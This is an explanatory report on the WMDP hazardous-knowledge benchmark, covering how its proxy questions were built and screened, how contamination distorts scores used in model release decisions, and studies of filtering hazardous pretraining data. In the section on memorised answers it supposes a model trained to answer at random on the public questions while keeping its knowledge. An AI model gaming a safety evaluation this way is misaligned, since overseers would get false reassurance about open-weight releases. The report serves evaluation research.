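# Hazardous-knowledge benchmark questions in AI training data and commercially licensed datasets

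## What are hazardous-knowledge question sets, and how are they made?

A hazardous-knowledge question set is a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) whose questions cover knowledge relevant to building or using weapons. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in March 2024 with a large group of outside experts. The current version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

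Anyone can download the file. Its makers intended researchers to put the questions to a model and count the right answers, but a developer can also add the questions and answers to a model's training data. A company that assembles question-and-answer data, either to sell or to release for free under a licence that allows commercial use, can copy the file into its product along with many others. People who build datasets disagree about whether to train on such questions and whether to redistribute them. One worry is that the test stops being useful once models have seen the answers, and another is that the questions teach something dangerous. However, the questions are already public, and some safety research depends on them. The weight of each point depends largely on what the questions contain and how their writers chose them.

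A training corpus is the text from which a model learns. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training that adjusts a finished model on a smaller body of text. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune. Knowledge is dual-use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses, as most knowledge of computer security does.

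### What the makers wanted

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), which introduced the WMDP question set, criticises how AI companies tested for dangerous knowledge at the time. The companies wrote their own evaluations, ran them by hand and kept them private, so outside researchers could not use them to work on defences. The evaluations also covered only a few specific routes to an attack, and a model that did badly on those might still do well on others.

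A public set of questions, WMDP, was meant to fill this gap. The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, says it can be used to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model holds and to evaluate unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues published one such method, RMU, alongside the questions. Developers ordinarily train models to score higher on benchmarks, but an unlearning method succeeds when it lowers a model's WMDP score without changing its scores on general tests.

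Development cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 per question in the first release, which is expensive for an academic dataset. More than twenty academic institutions, technical consultancies and industry partners took part.

### From threat models to questions

For each of the three fields, the experts began with a threat model, which described the stages an attacker would have to go through and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality.

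In biology, the first stage is having the idea for an attack. The attacker then repeatedly designs, builds and tests an agent, learning from each result, and finally releases it. Li and colleagues concentrate on agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic, because they expect these to account for most of the new risk from biotechnology, but some questions concern non-transmissible agents such as anthrax. Questions on the idea stage draw on the history of biological weapons and on published research into making pathogens more transmissible or virulent. Questions on the later stages cover laboratory methods and the assays that measure a virus's characteristics. Li and colleagues deliberately added nothing on the release of pandemic agents beyond what the historical material covers, and they say that an open benchmark cannot list every dual-use area of biology. They included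 areas that show what a model should not pass on, provided that publishing the questions openly was unlikely to add much risk.

The cybersecurity questions follow four stages of an attack: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, delivering the attack, and keeping control of the compromised machine. Li and colleagues emphasize the second stage. It is often the hardest, and can take skilled people years against a valuable target, but once someone has packaged an exploit into a tool, people with far less skill can use it. A model that helped with this stage would therefore remove the step that now holds most attackers back.

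The chemistry threat model covers obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment. It assumes an attacker who works outside a regulated laboratory and must avoid the authorities' attention, so some questions concern procurement and detection as well as chemistry. Li and colleagues treat the chemistry questions more cautiously than the rest of the set. They consider them useful for measurement, but were unsure whether removing the knowledge from a model would justify the damage to its general abilities, and they ran no unlearning experiments for chemistry.

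One objection to testing knowledge, at least in biology, is that an attacker's real obstacles are equipment and reagents. Li and colleagues answer that these obstacles may shrink as laboratories automate and outsource more of their work, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. They add that knowledge of a more harmful agent raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These replies seem reasonable as far as they go, but they imply that knowledge is one input among several, which limits what any quiz can establish about danger.

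### Why the questions stop short of the dangerous part

A public test of weapons knowledge would spread dangerous facts if its questions contained them. To avoid this, Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, which they colour green, yellow and red.

- Green is general knowledge that a model ought to keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware.
- Yellow is specialist knowledge that leads towards weapons, such as expert-level virology or the search for software vulnerabilities.
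- Red is the weapons knowledge itself: how to make a particular biological weapon, or how to attack a power grid.

All the questions in WMDP are meant to come from the yellow level. Green questions would not measure dangerous knowledge, and an unlearning method that targeted them would damage the model for ordinary users. Red questions would measure dangerous knowledge directly, but publishing them would help attackers. The benchmark therefore uses yellow questions as proxies for red ones, which is why "proxy" is in its name. They ask about knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge or needed before it.

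The proxies were found in three ways, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a bakers' guild wants to know whether a model could reproduce its secret honey cake, but the test must not include the recipe.

The guild could ask about a *precursor*, a skill a baker needs before attempting the cake, such as heating honey without burning it. In WMDP, published research on enhancing known pathogens is treated as a precursor to creating new viruses. The guild could also ask about a *neighbour*, such as the resting time of a similar layer cake whose recipe is in every cookbook. Li and colleagues used neighbours mainly in chemistry, where a single topic can include both innocuous and very sensitive questions, and they collected questions close to the boundary between the two. Finally, the guild could ask about a *component*, such as the sour-cream filling. A cyberweapon also has components,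 including a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and Li and colleagues wrote questions about those whose use is mainly offensive.

A question in the honey-cake test might read, "Why does a baker chill the dough before rolling it?", with the options (A) to make it firmer, (B) to activate the yeast, (C) to darken the crust and (D) to remove the sugar. WMDP questions have the same form, with four options and one right answer. The evaluator gives the model the question and options, and counts as its answer the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25%. The format was chosen mainly because it needs no human grader, so any research group can run the whole set cheaply and get comparable results.

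The three kinds of proxy support different inferences. A person who does not know the precursor very probably cannot do what comes after it, though a language model might have memorised the later fact without the earlier one. Knowledge of neighbours is only correlated with hazardous knowledge, in that a model that correctly answers questions about published information has probably been trained on a good deal of related text. Someone can know every component and still fail to put them together. Whether the proxies work therefore has to be tested.

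### The screening

Questions written to the yellow level could still fall outside it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the set could inadvertently guide misuse. To reduce that risk, they put the draft questions through several rounds of review.

The domain experts first flagged any questions they thought sensitive, each using their own view of the risks. A single flag was enough to exclude a question immediately. Discussion among the academics and consultants then showed that most of the concern was about biology and chemistry. For those two fields, the authors added a step they call cross-checking, in which two further experts decided whether each question contained sensitive information. The cybersecurity questions did not go through this step. Finally, outside lawyers helped to assess whether publication would comply with the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations and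 Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the transfer of weapons-related and dual-use goods and technical information.

The procedure favours caution, since one expert's doubt could remove a question, but it also relies on individual judgement. Li and colleagues give no common written standard for "sensitive" and no figure for how often the reviewers disagreed, so an outsider cannot tell how clearly yellow questions differ from red ones. The legal review was narrower than the experts' review, because a text can be lawful to export and still be unwise to publish.

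### The 122 withheld questions

The experts removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information. Li and colleagues kept these private as a held-out set, so that no model could train on them, and used them to check whether the public questions are good proxies. If they are, a model's score on the public questions should track its score on the private ones.

Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, on both sets before and after applying RMU. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to these figures both times. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

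The result only weakly supports such a general conclusion. It compares two versions of one model, and two points will show a trend whenever both scores move in the same direction. The question set is also small. By the usual formula for sampling error, a score near 60% on 122 questions has a margin of about nine percentage points either way, so scores described as "similar" could still differ by a fair amount.

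Using unlearning as the source of variation has a further problem. Li and colleagues report that RMU also greatly reduced the model's performance on introductory virology, which is textbook material. A method that damages a model's knowledge of a whole subject will lower its score on almost any questions about that subject, including the withheld ones, whether or not the public questions are especially close to the dangerous material. A more persuasive test would compare many unmodified models of different sizes and training histories to see whether the public and private scores rank them in the same order.

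The check also covers only biology, and the withheld questions test knowledge in question-and-answer form, as the public ones do. Li and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an empirical demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The experiment does not show this, because nobody used the model to attempt a harmful task or a harmless substitute for one.

### From 4,157 questions to 3,668

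The first release had 4,157 questions. This number still appears in the launch post and in older copies of the paper, which also refer to CUT, an unlearning method that RMU replaced. The version that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Later papers still use these counts, including *ICCU* (May 2026), a paper on unlearning. More than half of the questions are on cybersecurity, so an average over the whole set depends mostly on the cybersecurity results.

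The change came on 23 April 2024. In a notice in the Center for AI Safety's repository for *The WMDP Benchmark*, the maintainers said they had modified the questions because of data formatting and text encoding faults. They had also removed some cybersecurity questions for excessive length, which made fixed-size batches awkward to run, and some biology questions for having too little dual-use potential. They credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in connection with the biology removals. The notice does not break down the 489 lost questions by reason.

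The biology removals are the most informative because the maintainers took out questions that were too harmless to belong, whereas the original screening looked for questions that were too dangerous to publish. Experts had written and checked these questions, but some had evidently still landed in the green level. Readers therefore can't assume from the file's name that every item in it is hazardous, especially if they still have a copy of the first release.

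An earlier correction, on 8 March 2024, addressed a fault a user had found in how the order of answer options was randomised in the cybersecurity questions. Order matters because a model that tends to choose one letter can score above or below chance if the right answers are not spread evenly across the letters.

Scores from the two releases are close but not interchangeable. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity in the first release's results, and 63.7% and 44.0% in the later results. Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model, went from 45.8% to 49.7% on cybersecurity. The changed questions most likely explain the differences, and comparisons across papers that ignore the version can be off by several points.

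### What a score shows

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They do not think a high score necessarily makes a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They suggest that a model scoring above some threshold could go on to a fuller evaluation, such as one in which biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from it.

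On this account, a low score supports a stronger conclusion than a high one, but the WMDP paper warns that even a low score has limits. The question set is fixed while threats change, so a model could score poorly on WMDP and still know about dangers that arose after 2024. The paper says that relying on WMDP alone after unlearning may give a false sense of safety. For open-weight models, a low score may not last, since a malicious user can restore the removed knowledge.

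The multiple-choice format limits what these questions can measure. Picking the right letter shows that a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one, but not that it would give a user timely and usable help during a real project. Some questions make sense only with their options in view ("Which of the following...?"), while others would work as open questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous documents before training, used OpenAI's o3 model to sort the biology questions into these two groups before rewriting the suitable ones in a form that does not display the options.

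Li and colleagues also note that the experts drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which were probably in the training corpora of the models under test. A model might then answer correctly because it had memorised a sentence, and its score would look the same as if it had understood the biology. To address this, Li and colleagues propose writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends.

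## What happens to the test when a model has trained on its questions?

A benchmark is contaminated for a model when its questions or answers are in that model's training data. The model may score well because it has memorised the answers. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) notes that many developers have found benchmark questions in their own training data. It cites an estimate that contamination may have raised the scores of Meta's Llama 3 models by up to 8 percentage points on one common benchmark and 14 on another.

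An inflated score on a mathematics or reading benchmark misleads people about how useful the model is, but they tend to find out when they use it. Ordinary use does not expose an inflated hazard score, because users do not check it by trying to build a weapon. Developers also cite hazard scores when judging whether a model is safe to release, and they cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

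### Two release decisions that cite WMDP

One such judgement is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company's first open-weight model. Reflection tested Beam on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, and it answered 62.4% correctly. Scores for all the models compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3 (78.2%), GLM-5.2 (77.5%) and Kimi K3 (77%), all open-weight models from Chinese developers, scored highest.

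Reflection concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge was comparable to that of other open-weight models and rated its chemical-weapons risk "Limited". On the company's scale, "Limited" means that the model does not materially help attackers over defenders, or add to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. Reflection also cites an outside evaluation and the practical barriers to misuse, but the WMDP score is the only test result in the chemistry section, so the conclusion depends a good deal on that score.

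Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) depends less heavily on WMDP. The Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared it with three existing open-weight models: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
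| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |

The margins of error are about two points for biology and cybersecurity and four and a half for chemistry. CWM came last in biology and chemistry and third in cybersecurity. Meta also ran hacking challenges and several other biology tests, some of them private. CWM mostly did about as well as the comparison models or worse. Meta concluded that CWM was within the "moderate" risk threshold of its safety framework and that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

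Neither company shows that its WMDP scores are free of contamination. Reflection removed pretraining documents that overlapped heavily with certain evaluation sets, but does not name the sets in its account of that step. It also could not clean the training data of the other companies' models. Meta lists the limitations of its cybersecurity tests and of its chemical and biological tests, including incomplete coverage and sampling error, but neither list includes contamination.

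### What memorised answers do to a score

If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. For a model that can answer 40% of the questions, random picks add another 15 points, for an expected score of 55%.

Now suppose that the model has also memorised a share *m* of the questions, spread evenly over those it knew and those it did not. It gets all the memorised ones right and does as before on the remainder:

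score = *m* + (1 − *m*)(*k* + (1 − *k*)/4)

If a model that would otherwise score 55% has memorised half the questions, its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 77.5%. That is a rise of 22.5 points with no gain in subject knowledge. The best and worst models in Meta's biology results are only 8.3 points apart.

Rearranging the formula gives 1 − ¾(1 − *k*)(1 − *m*). Swapping *k* and *m* doesn't change the result, so a single score cannot separate knowledge from memorisation. An uncontaminated model that knows half the answers scores 62.5%, and so does a model that knows none of them but has memorised half the questions. Beam's chemistry score of 62.4% could reflect either, though nothing in Reflection's report suggests that Beam had memorised the questions.

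This is a simplification, because real models can rule out some options even when they can't identify the correct answer, and they may have only partly memorized some questions. Both effects change the numbers, but they don't make it any easier to recover two unknowns from one score.

When a developer considers a model's hazard score alone, an inflated score makes the model seem more knowledgeable than it is, and the developer may delay a release or add restrictions unnecessarily. But Reflection and Meta both judged their models by comparison with others. If the older models in a comparison have memorised the questions and the new one has not, the new one will look less knowledgeable even if it knows just as much. By the formula, a model with Beam's level of chemical knowledge would reach GLM-5.3's score of 78.2% if it had memorised about 42% of the questions. There is no evidence that GLM-5.3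 did so. A developer who relies on a comparison therefore needs to know about contamination in every model compared.

A developer can also train a model to do badly on the public questions. Suppose the model that scores 55% learns to answer at random on 80% of them and keeps all its knowledge of the subject. It will get a quarter of that 80% right and 55% of the remainder, for a total of 31%. This looks like near-total ignorance, but on questions outside the public set the model would still score 55%. Li and colleagues' small test model scored almost the same, 31.2%, on biology after unlearning, which is why their check against the 122 withheld questions was necessary. (Training the model to answer *wrongly* on those questions would be easier to spot, because its score would fall to 11%, well below chance.)

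This can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer who tries many versions of an unlearning method and keeps whichever lowers the WMDP score most may end up with one that suppresses correct answers only to those questions. The low score then gives false reassurance, which is the more serious error for an open-weight model because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies other people already have.

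### How many repetitions it takes

The size of *m* in practice depends partly on how often each question appears in the training data. One copy among trillions of words may have no detectable effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured the effect of repetition by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They inserted questions from seven ordinary benchmarks, with the right answers, at scattered points in the training text. They included 8,000 questions four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times. They left out a further 10,000 questions for comparison.

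The model scored about one percentage point higher on questions it had seen four times than on those it had never seen, and 19 points higher on questions it had seen 144 times. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that contamination affected the larger ones more. To save money, they ran nine other experiments in the same training runs, but they tested for interference between experiments and found no sign of it.

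The design came from Bordt and colleagues, who found a much larger effect. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on questions that were not in its training data, 68% on those that appeared four times and 95% on those that appeared 144 times.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much other text the models trained on. Bordt and colleagues measure this against the Chinchilla rule, a guideline from a 2022 study that recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model had the recommended amount, while Bordt and Pawelczyk's model had about seven times as much. When Bordt and colleagues trained a smaller model on twice the recommended amount, including 12 copies of a question raised the model's score by 18 points. When they used 15 times the recommended amount, they could no longer measure any effect.

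The explanation is that models forget questions they saw earlier in training. When Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions early in training and then continued with clean text, the advantage shrank steadily. After further training on five times the recommended amount of text, it had disappeared even for questions the model had seen 144 times. They found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Training on four copies of each question raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. A gain of about two points remained on two of the four benchmarks, with no measurable gain on the other two.

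Bordt and Pawelczyk did not quite reproduce the complete forgetting. In their run, a small but statistically significant effect remained for the questions repeated 144 times and for those repeated four times, but not for the groups in between. They suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly from the start. If so, the one-point effect of four copies is also too small to attribute confidently to contamination.

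Forgetting also depends on the later training data. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text, the forgetting levelled off before the advantage had disappeared. They also found that models retained questions best when the copies were evenly spaced through training.

This suggests that a few copies of WMDP questions picked up from the web early in a long training run will probably have little effect on a model's score. Copies in a question-and-answer dataset used for fine-tuning are more worrying. Fine-tuning comes near the end of training, so little new text follows to displace what the model has memorised, and developers often go through such data more than once. But neither study tested fine-tuning on benchmark questions, and the largest model in either had seven billion parameters. Both also used exact copies of the test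 text, so they did not measure the effect of reworded or translated copies.

It is also hard to place a current model on the scale. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, about 2.4 times the Chinchilla amount for its 501 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues found large effects in that range. However, Beam uses only about 23 billion parameters for any one token. By that count, it had about 51 times the Chinchilla amount, and the effects of early contamination should have faded. The experiments used models that apply all their parameters to every token, so they do not show which count is right.

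### Questions that give away their answers

A model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject or having seen the question before. Suppose the bakers' guild asks why a baker leaves a honey cake overnight before serving it, and offers these options:

- (A) to cool the tin
- (B) so that the cream can soak into the layers and soften them
- (C) to add sugar
- (D) to save eggs

Someone who saw only the options could guess B, because it is the longest and most specific and sounds like an explanation. Question writers easily create this pattern because they take care to make the right answer precise and put less effort into the wrong ones.

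*Deep Ignorance* reports that some of WMDP's biology questions have this weakness and presents two alternatives. "Robust MCQA" keeps the multiple-choice format but leaves out questions that a model can answer from the options alone. "Verified Cloze" is a fill-in test without displayed options. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question. In the honey-cake example, the model could no longer compare B with its shorter neighbours and choose the one that looked most like an answer.

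The multiple-choice and fill-in formats can give different results for the same model. In one experiment on models trained without documents on hazardous biology, researchers looked for a change to a model's internal activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it while the model answered other questions. The change was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but did not work on the fill-in version. The researchers speculate that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, even the cleaned-up multiple-choice set can overstate what a model knows.

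A model that trains on the WMDP file might also learn its writers' habits, such as how they phrase a right answer. It would then do better on questions by the same writers, even ones it had never seen, without having learned any biology.

The fill-in format is a good defence against guessing from the options, but a model that has seen a question with its answer can still complete the sentence from memory. Bordt and colleagues scored their models by the probability of different completions, and the models still got about 95% on the questions they had seen most often.

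### Telling memorisation from knowledge

A developer can search its own training data for the questions, and many do so to remove them. Outsiders usually cannot see the data, so they have to infer from the model's answers whether it trained on the questions.

The most direct method is to compare the public questions with a held-out set. Memorising the public questions does not help with the held-out ones, so the second score supplies what the first one lacks. Under the simple formula, the memorised share is

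*m* = 1 − (1 − public score)/(1 − held-out score)

For the model that scored 77.5% on the public questions and 55% on the held-out ones, this gives 1 − 0.225/0.45, or one half, as it should. A model that has learned to fail on the public questions will score higher on the held-out set, so the comparison detects that too.

Small effects are hard to detect with a small held-out set. WMDP has only 122 withheld questions for comparison. A gap of 22.5 points would still be obvious, but if the same model had memorised less than about a fifth of the public questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

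The two sets must also be equally difficult, which is most likely if a single pool of questions is split at random. Experts picked out WMDP's withheld questions as sensitive, so that split was not random. The sets must not overlap in content either. Bordt and colleagues found that all the common benchmarks contain near-duplicates, or questions whose text reveals the answer to another question. A model that has memorised one of a pair may also get the other right.

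Even without near-duplicates, training on one set of questions can raise the score on a related set. Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set rose by 6.2 points. Comparing a model's score on the public questions with its score on a closely similar held-out set may therefore understate how much the training raised the public score.

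Rewording the questions is easier than keeping a separate set. "Why does a baker chill the dough before rolling it?" could become "What does an hour in the fridge do for dough that is about to be rolled out?", with the options in a new order. A model that had memorised only the original wording would do worse on the new version, while one that understood why dough is chilled would do about as well. The result is harder to interpret if the contaminated model gets both versions right. The model may have known the answer already, or it may have learned the fact from the benchmark, in which case the test is measuring real knowledge even though the question was in the training data.

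Some evidence suggests that small models do not pick up usable facts easily. In another part of their training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted 26 million tokens of paraphrases of four texts about invented people and places. By the end, the model could answer 25% of the factual questions about them. This was not a direct comparison with memorised test questions, and a larger model would probably learn faster, so rewording still needs testing on models of the size that companies release.

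New questions avoid many of these problems if their writers keep them private or finish them after the model's training data ends. At WMDP's original cost of roughly $50 per question, replacing the 408 chemistry questions would cost about $20,000. That is modest for a company that trains large models, though it would need to find suitable experts and write new questions again if these leaked. Reflection used the public WMDP questions for chemistry, but it tested Beam's hacking ability on 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Irregular and gives their secrecy as a reason to rule out memorised solutions.

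Scores on new questions are not directly comparable with WMDP scores, because the new questions may be harder or test something different. In Meta's results, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are practically tied on WMDP biology, at 86.4% and 86.3%. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Meta classes as private and which covers problems in laboratory work, Maverick scored 27.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. Maverick may have memorised some of the WMDP questions, or it may know as much textbook biology as gpt-oss-120b but be worse at working out why an experiment failed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing both models on new questions of the same kind as WMDP's.

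## Does training on them make a model more dangerous?

A misleading test score is a problem for people who rely on the test, but it does not make the model dangerous. Training on the questions could make the model more dangerous by teaching it hazardous facts or by bringing out hazardous knowledge it already had. Either would be dangerous only if the knowledge helps someone who is trying to build a weapon. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

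### How much the questions contain

The WMDP set is small. Its 3,668 questions come to about 550,000 tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels, if the average question with its four options is 150 tokens long. That average is a guess, and some of the cybersecurity questions are longer, but doubling it would not change the comparison below.

Li and colleagues also assembled a forget corpus for biology, 24,453 research papers that an unlearning method can use to identify what to remove. It includes the papers the experts used to write the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* made two passes over the corpus in one experiment, totaling 305 million tokens, so one pass is about 150 million.

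| Text | Approximate tokens | Size relative to the question set |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions | 550,000 | 1 |
| Biology forget corpus | 150 million | 280 |
| Training data for each *Deep Ignorance* model | 550 billion | 1 million |
| Pretraining data for Reflection's Beam | 23.8 trillion | 43 million |

The biology questions alone would be about 190,000 tokens, which makes the forget corpus some 800 times larger than the questions written from it.

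Token counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. A typical paper in the forget corpus is about 6,000 tokens long, and many of those tokens cover background and methods, while a question compresses one finding into a sentence or two. A question with its answer marked gives the model one true statement and three false or inferior ones, so a model that learned the whole set perfectly would gain at most a few thousand separate facts. The answer key alone would fit in less than a kilobyte, because there are 3,668 questions and recording one choice out of four takes two bits.

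A model trained on much of the web would already have seen most of the facts in these questions, since many of the biology questions come from open-access papers. A small model that had never seen the papers might learn something from the questions, but probably not efficiently, because Bordt and Pawelczyk's small model learned few facts from millions of tokens of paraphrases.

### Answers with written reasoning

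This estimate covers only the questions and answers. Developers also train models on worked solutions, in which a person or another model explains how to reach the answer, and these can contain much more information.

One question in the honey-cake test asked why a baker chills the dough before rolling it, and the answer was that chilling makes it firmer. A written solution might add that the butter sets in the cold, that warm dough sticks and tears, and how long to leave it in the fridge. It might also rule out another option by explaining that yeast works better in the warmth. A reader would learn enough from the solution to correct a mistake, rather than just the one fact about dough in the bare question. Solutions of 500 tokens each would add about 1.8 million tokens to the whole WMDP set, more than three times the length of the questions.

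The source of the explanations matters more than their length. Experts screened the WMDP questions, but not explanations added later. If a stronger model writes those explanations, they can contain anything from its training, including material the experts would have kept out of the questions. The model being trained would then learn from the stronger model, with the questions serving only as prompts.

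Anthropic's researchers have treated answers to WMDP questions as hazardous text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares several classifiers for finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled examples, so they generated some. They produced the harmful examples by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing answer WMDP questions. The harmless examples were Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general academic knowledge. The best classifier separated the two groups with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean it found every harmful document with no false alarms.

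Chen and colleagues used these answers to test classifiers and did not measure what a model would learn from them. Their choice still suggests that anyone assembling training data would be sensible to distinguish WMDP questions with letter answers from the same questions with model-written explanations. Files of each kind can have the same name and number of entries, but the explanations are much closer to the text that Anthropic was trying to remove.

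### What models lose when developers leave documents out

The closest experimental evidence comes from filtering pretraining data. A developer removes documents on a hazardous subject, trains one model on the remaining data and another on the full dataset, and compares them to see how much the removed documents contributed.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed of these studies for language models. Researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their data filter first checked each document for 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers in the forget corpus. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, passed without further checks. A small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled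 documents then checked the rest and rejected those it classified as hazardous.

The researchers also tried a simpler version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. This discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, many of them harmless. On a mixed set of test documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but fewer than half of the documents it caught were hazardous. Even the full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

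The next table compares three of the models. One was trained on unfiltered data, and another on data filtered with only the word list. The third model's data was filtered with only the word list for the first 500 billion tokens and with both stages for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The hazard tests are the two cleaned-up versions of WMDP's biology questions, and random guessing scores 25% on each.

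| Model | Multiple-choice hazard test | Fill-in hazard test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the fill-in test. They did somewhat better than guessing on the multiple-choice test, perhaps because they could still rule out unlikely options. General ability hardly changed, and the model whose data was filtered with the classifier late in training scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one.

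The researchers then trained the filtered models on the forget corpus to see how quickly they would learn what they had missed. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates) and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little cost. They expect good training documents to be harder to obtain than computing time.

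Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They scored every pretraining document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models, one on filtered documents and the other on an equal number of unfiltered ones. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. They found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, but it is weaker evidence about capable models, because a model that starts so close to guessing has little knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would reverse the effect.

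Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second filtering stage for real pretraining data, using the classifier that had done best on model-written answers to WMDP questions. It worked poorly, and accuracy on the hazard questions rose slightly. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones. Results from one kind of text may not transfer to another, even when both concern the same subject.

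The third study concerns protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids much as text models train on words. Biologists use them to predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They left viral proteins out of some models' training data and compared these models with unfiltered ones of the same size.

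The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones between the smallest size and the largest, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much.

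The filter's effect was less even across viruses. At the largest size, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the loss on the basic task of filling in missing parts of a sequence. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. An average over all viral proteins could therefore give a developer too much confidence about any particular virus.

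The effect did not last. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the excluded sequences, performance on viral proteins returned almost completely, while performance on other proteins fell slightly. This training cost no more than about $80, even for the largest models. They also estimate that a run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available.

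*Deep Ignorance* calls filtering highly resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues call it "not durable". They disagree partly because they use different standards of comparison. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with other safeguards, which fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues compare the resources needed to reverse it with those an attacker could have. In both studies, the researchers already had the data that had been filtered out. An outsider who had to assemble it would need more resources, which supports the view in *Deep Ignorance* that documents may be harder to get than computing time.

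### From documents to questions

All three studies removed documents or protein sequences from pretraining data. None added a question set to a model's training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether doing so makes a model more dangerous.

Even so, the biology questions would probably teach little new hazardous knowledge to models like those in *Deep Ignorance*. A model trained without the hazardous papers was slow to acquire the knowledge even from two passes through 150 million tokens of them. The questions contain about an 800th as much text and none of the surrounding explanation. A model could memorise the questions quickly, but it would still lack most of what the papers contain.

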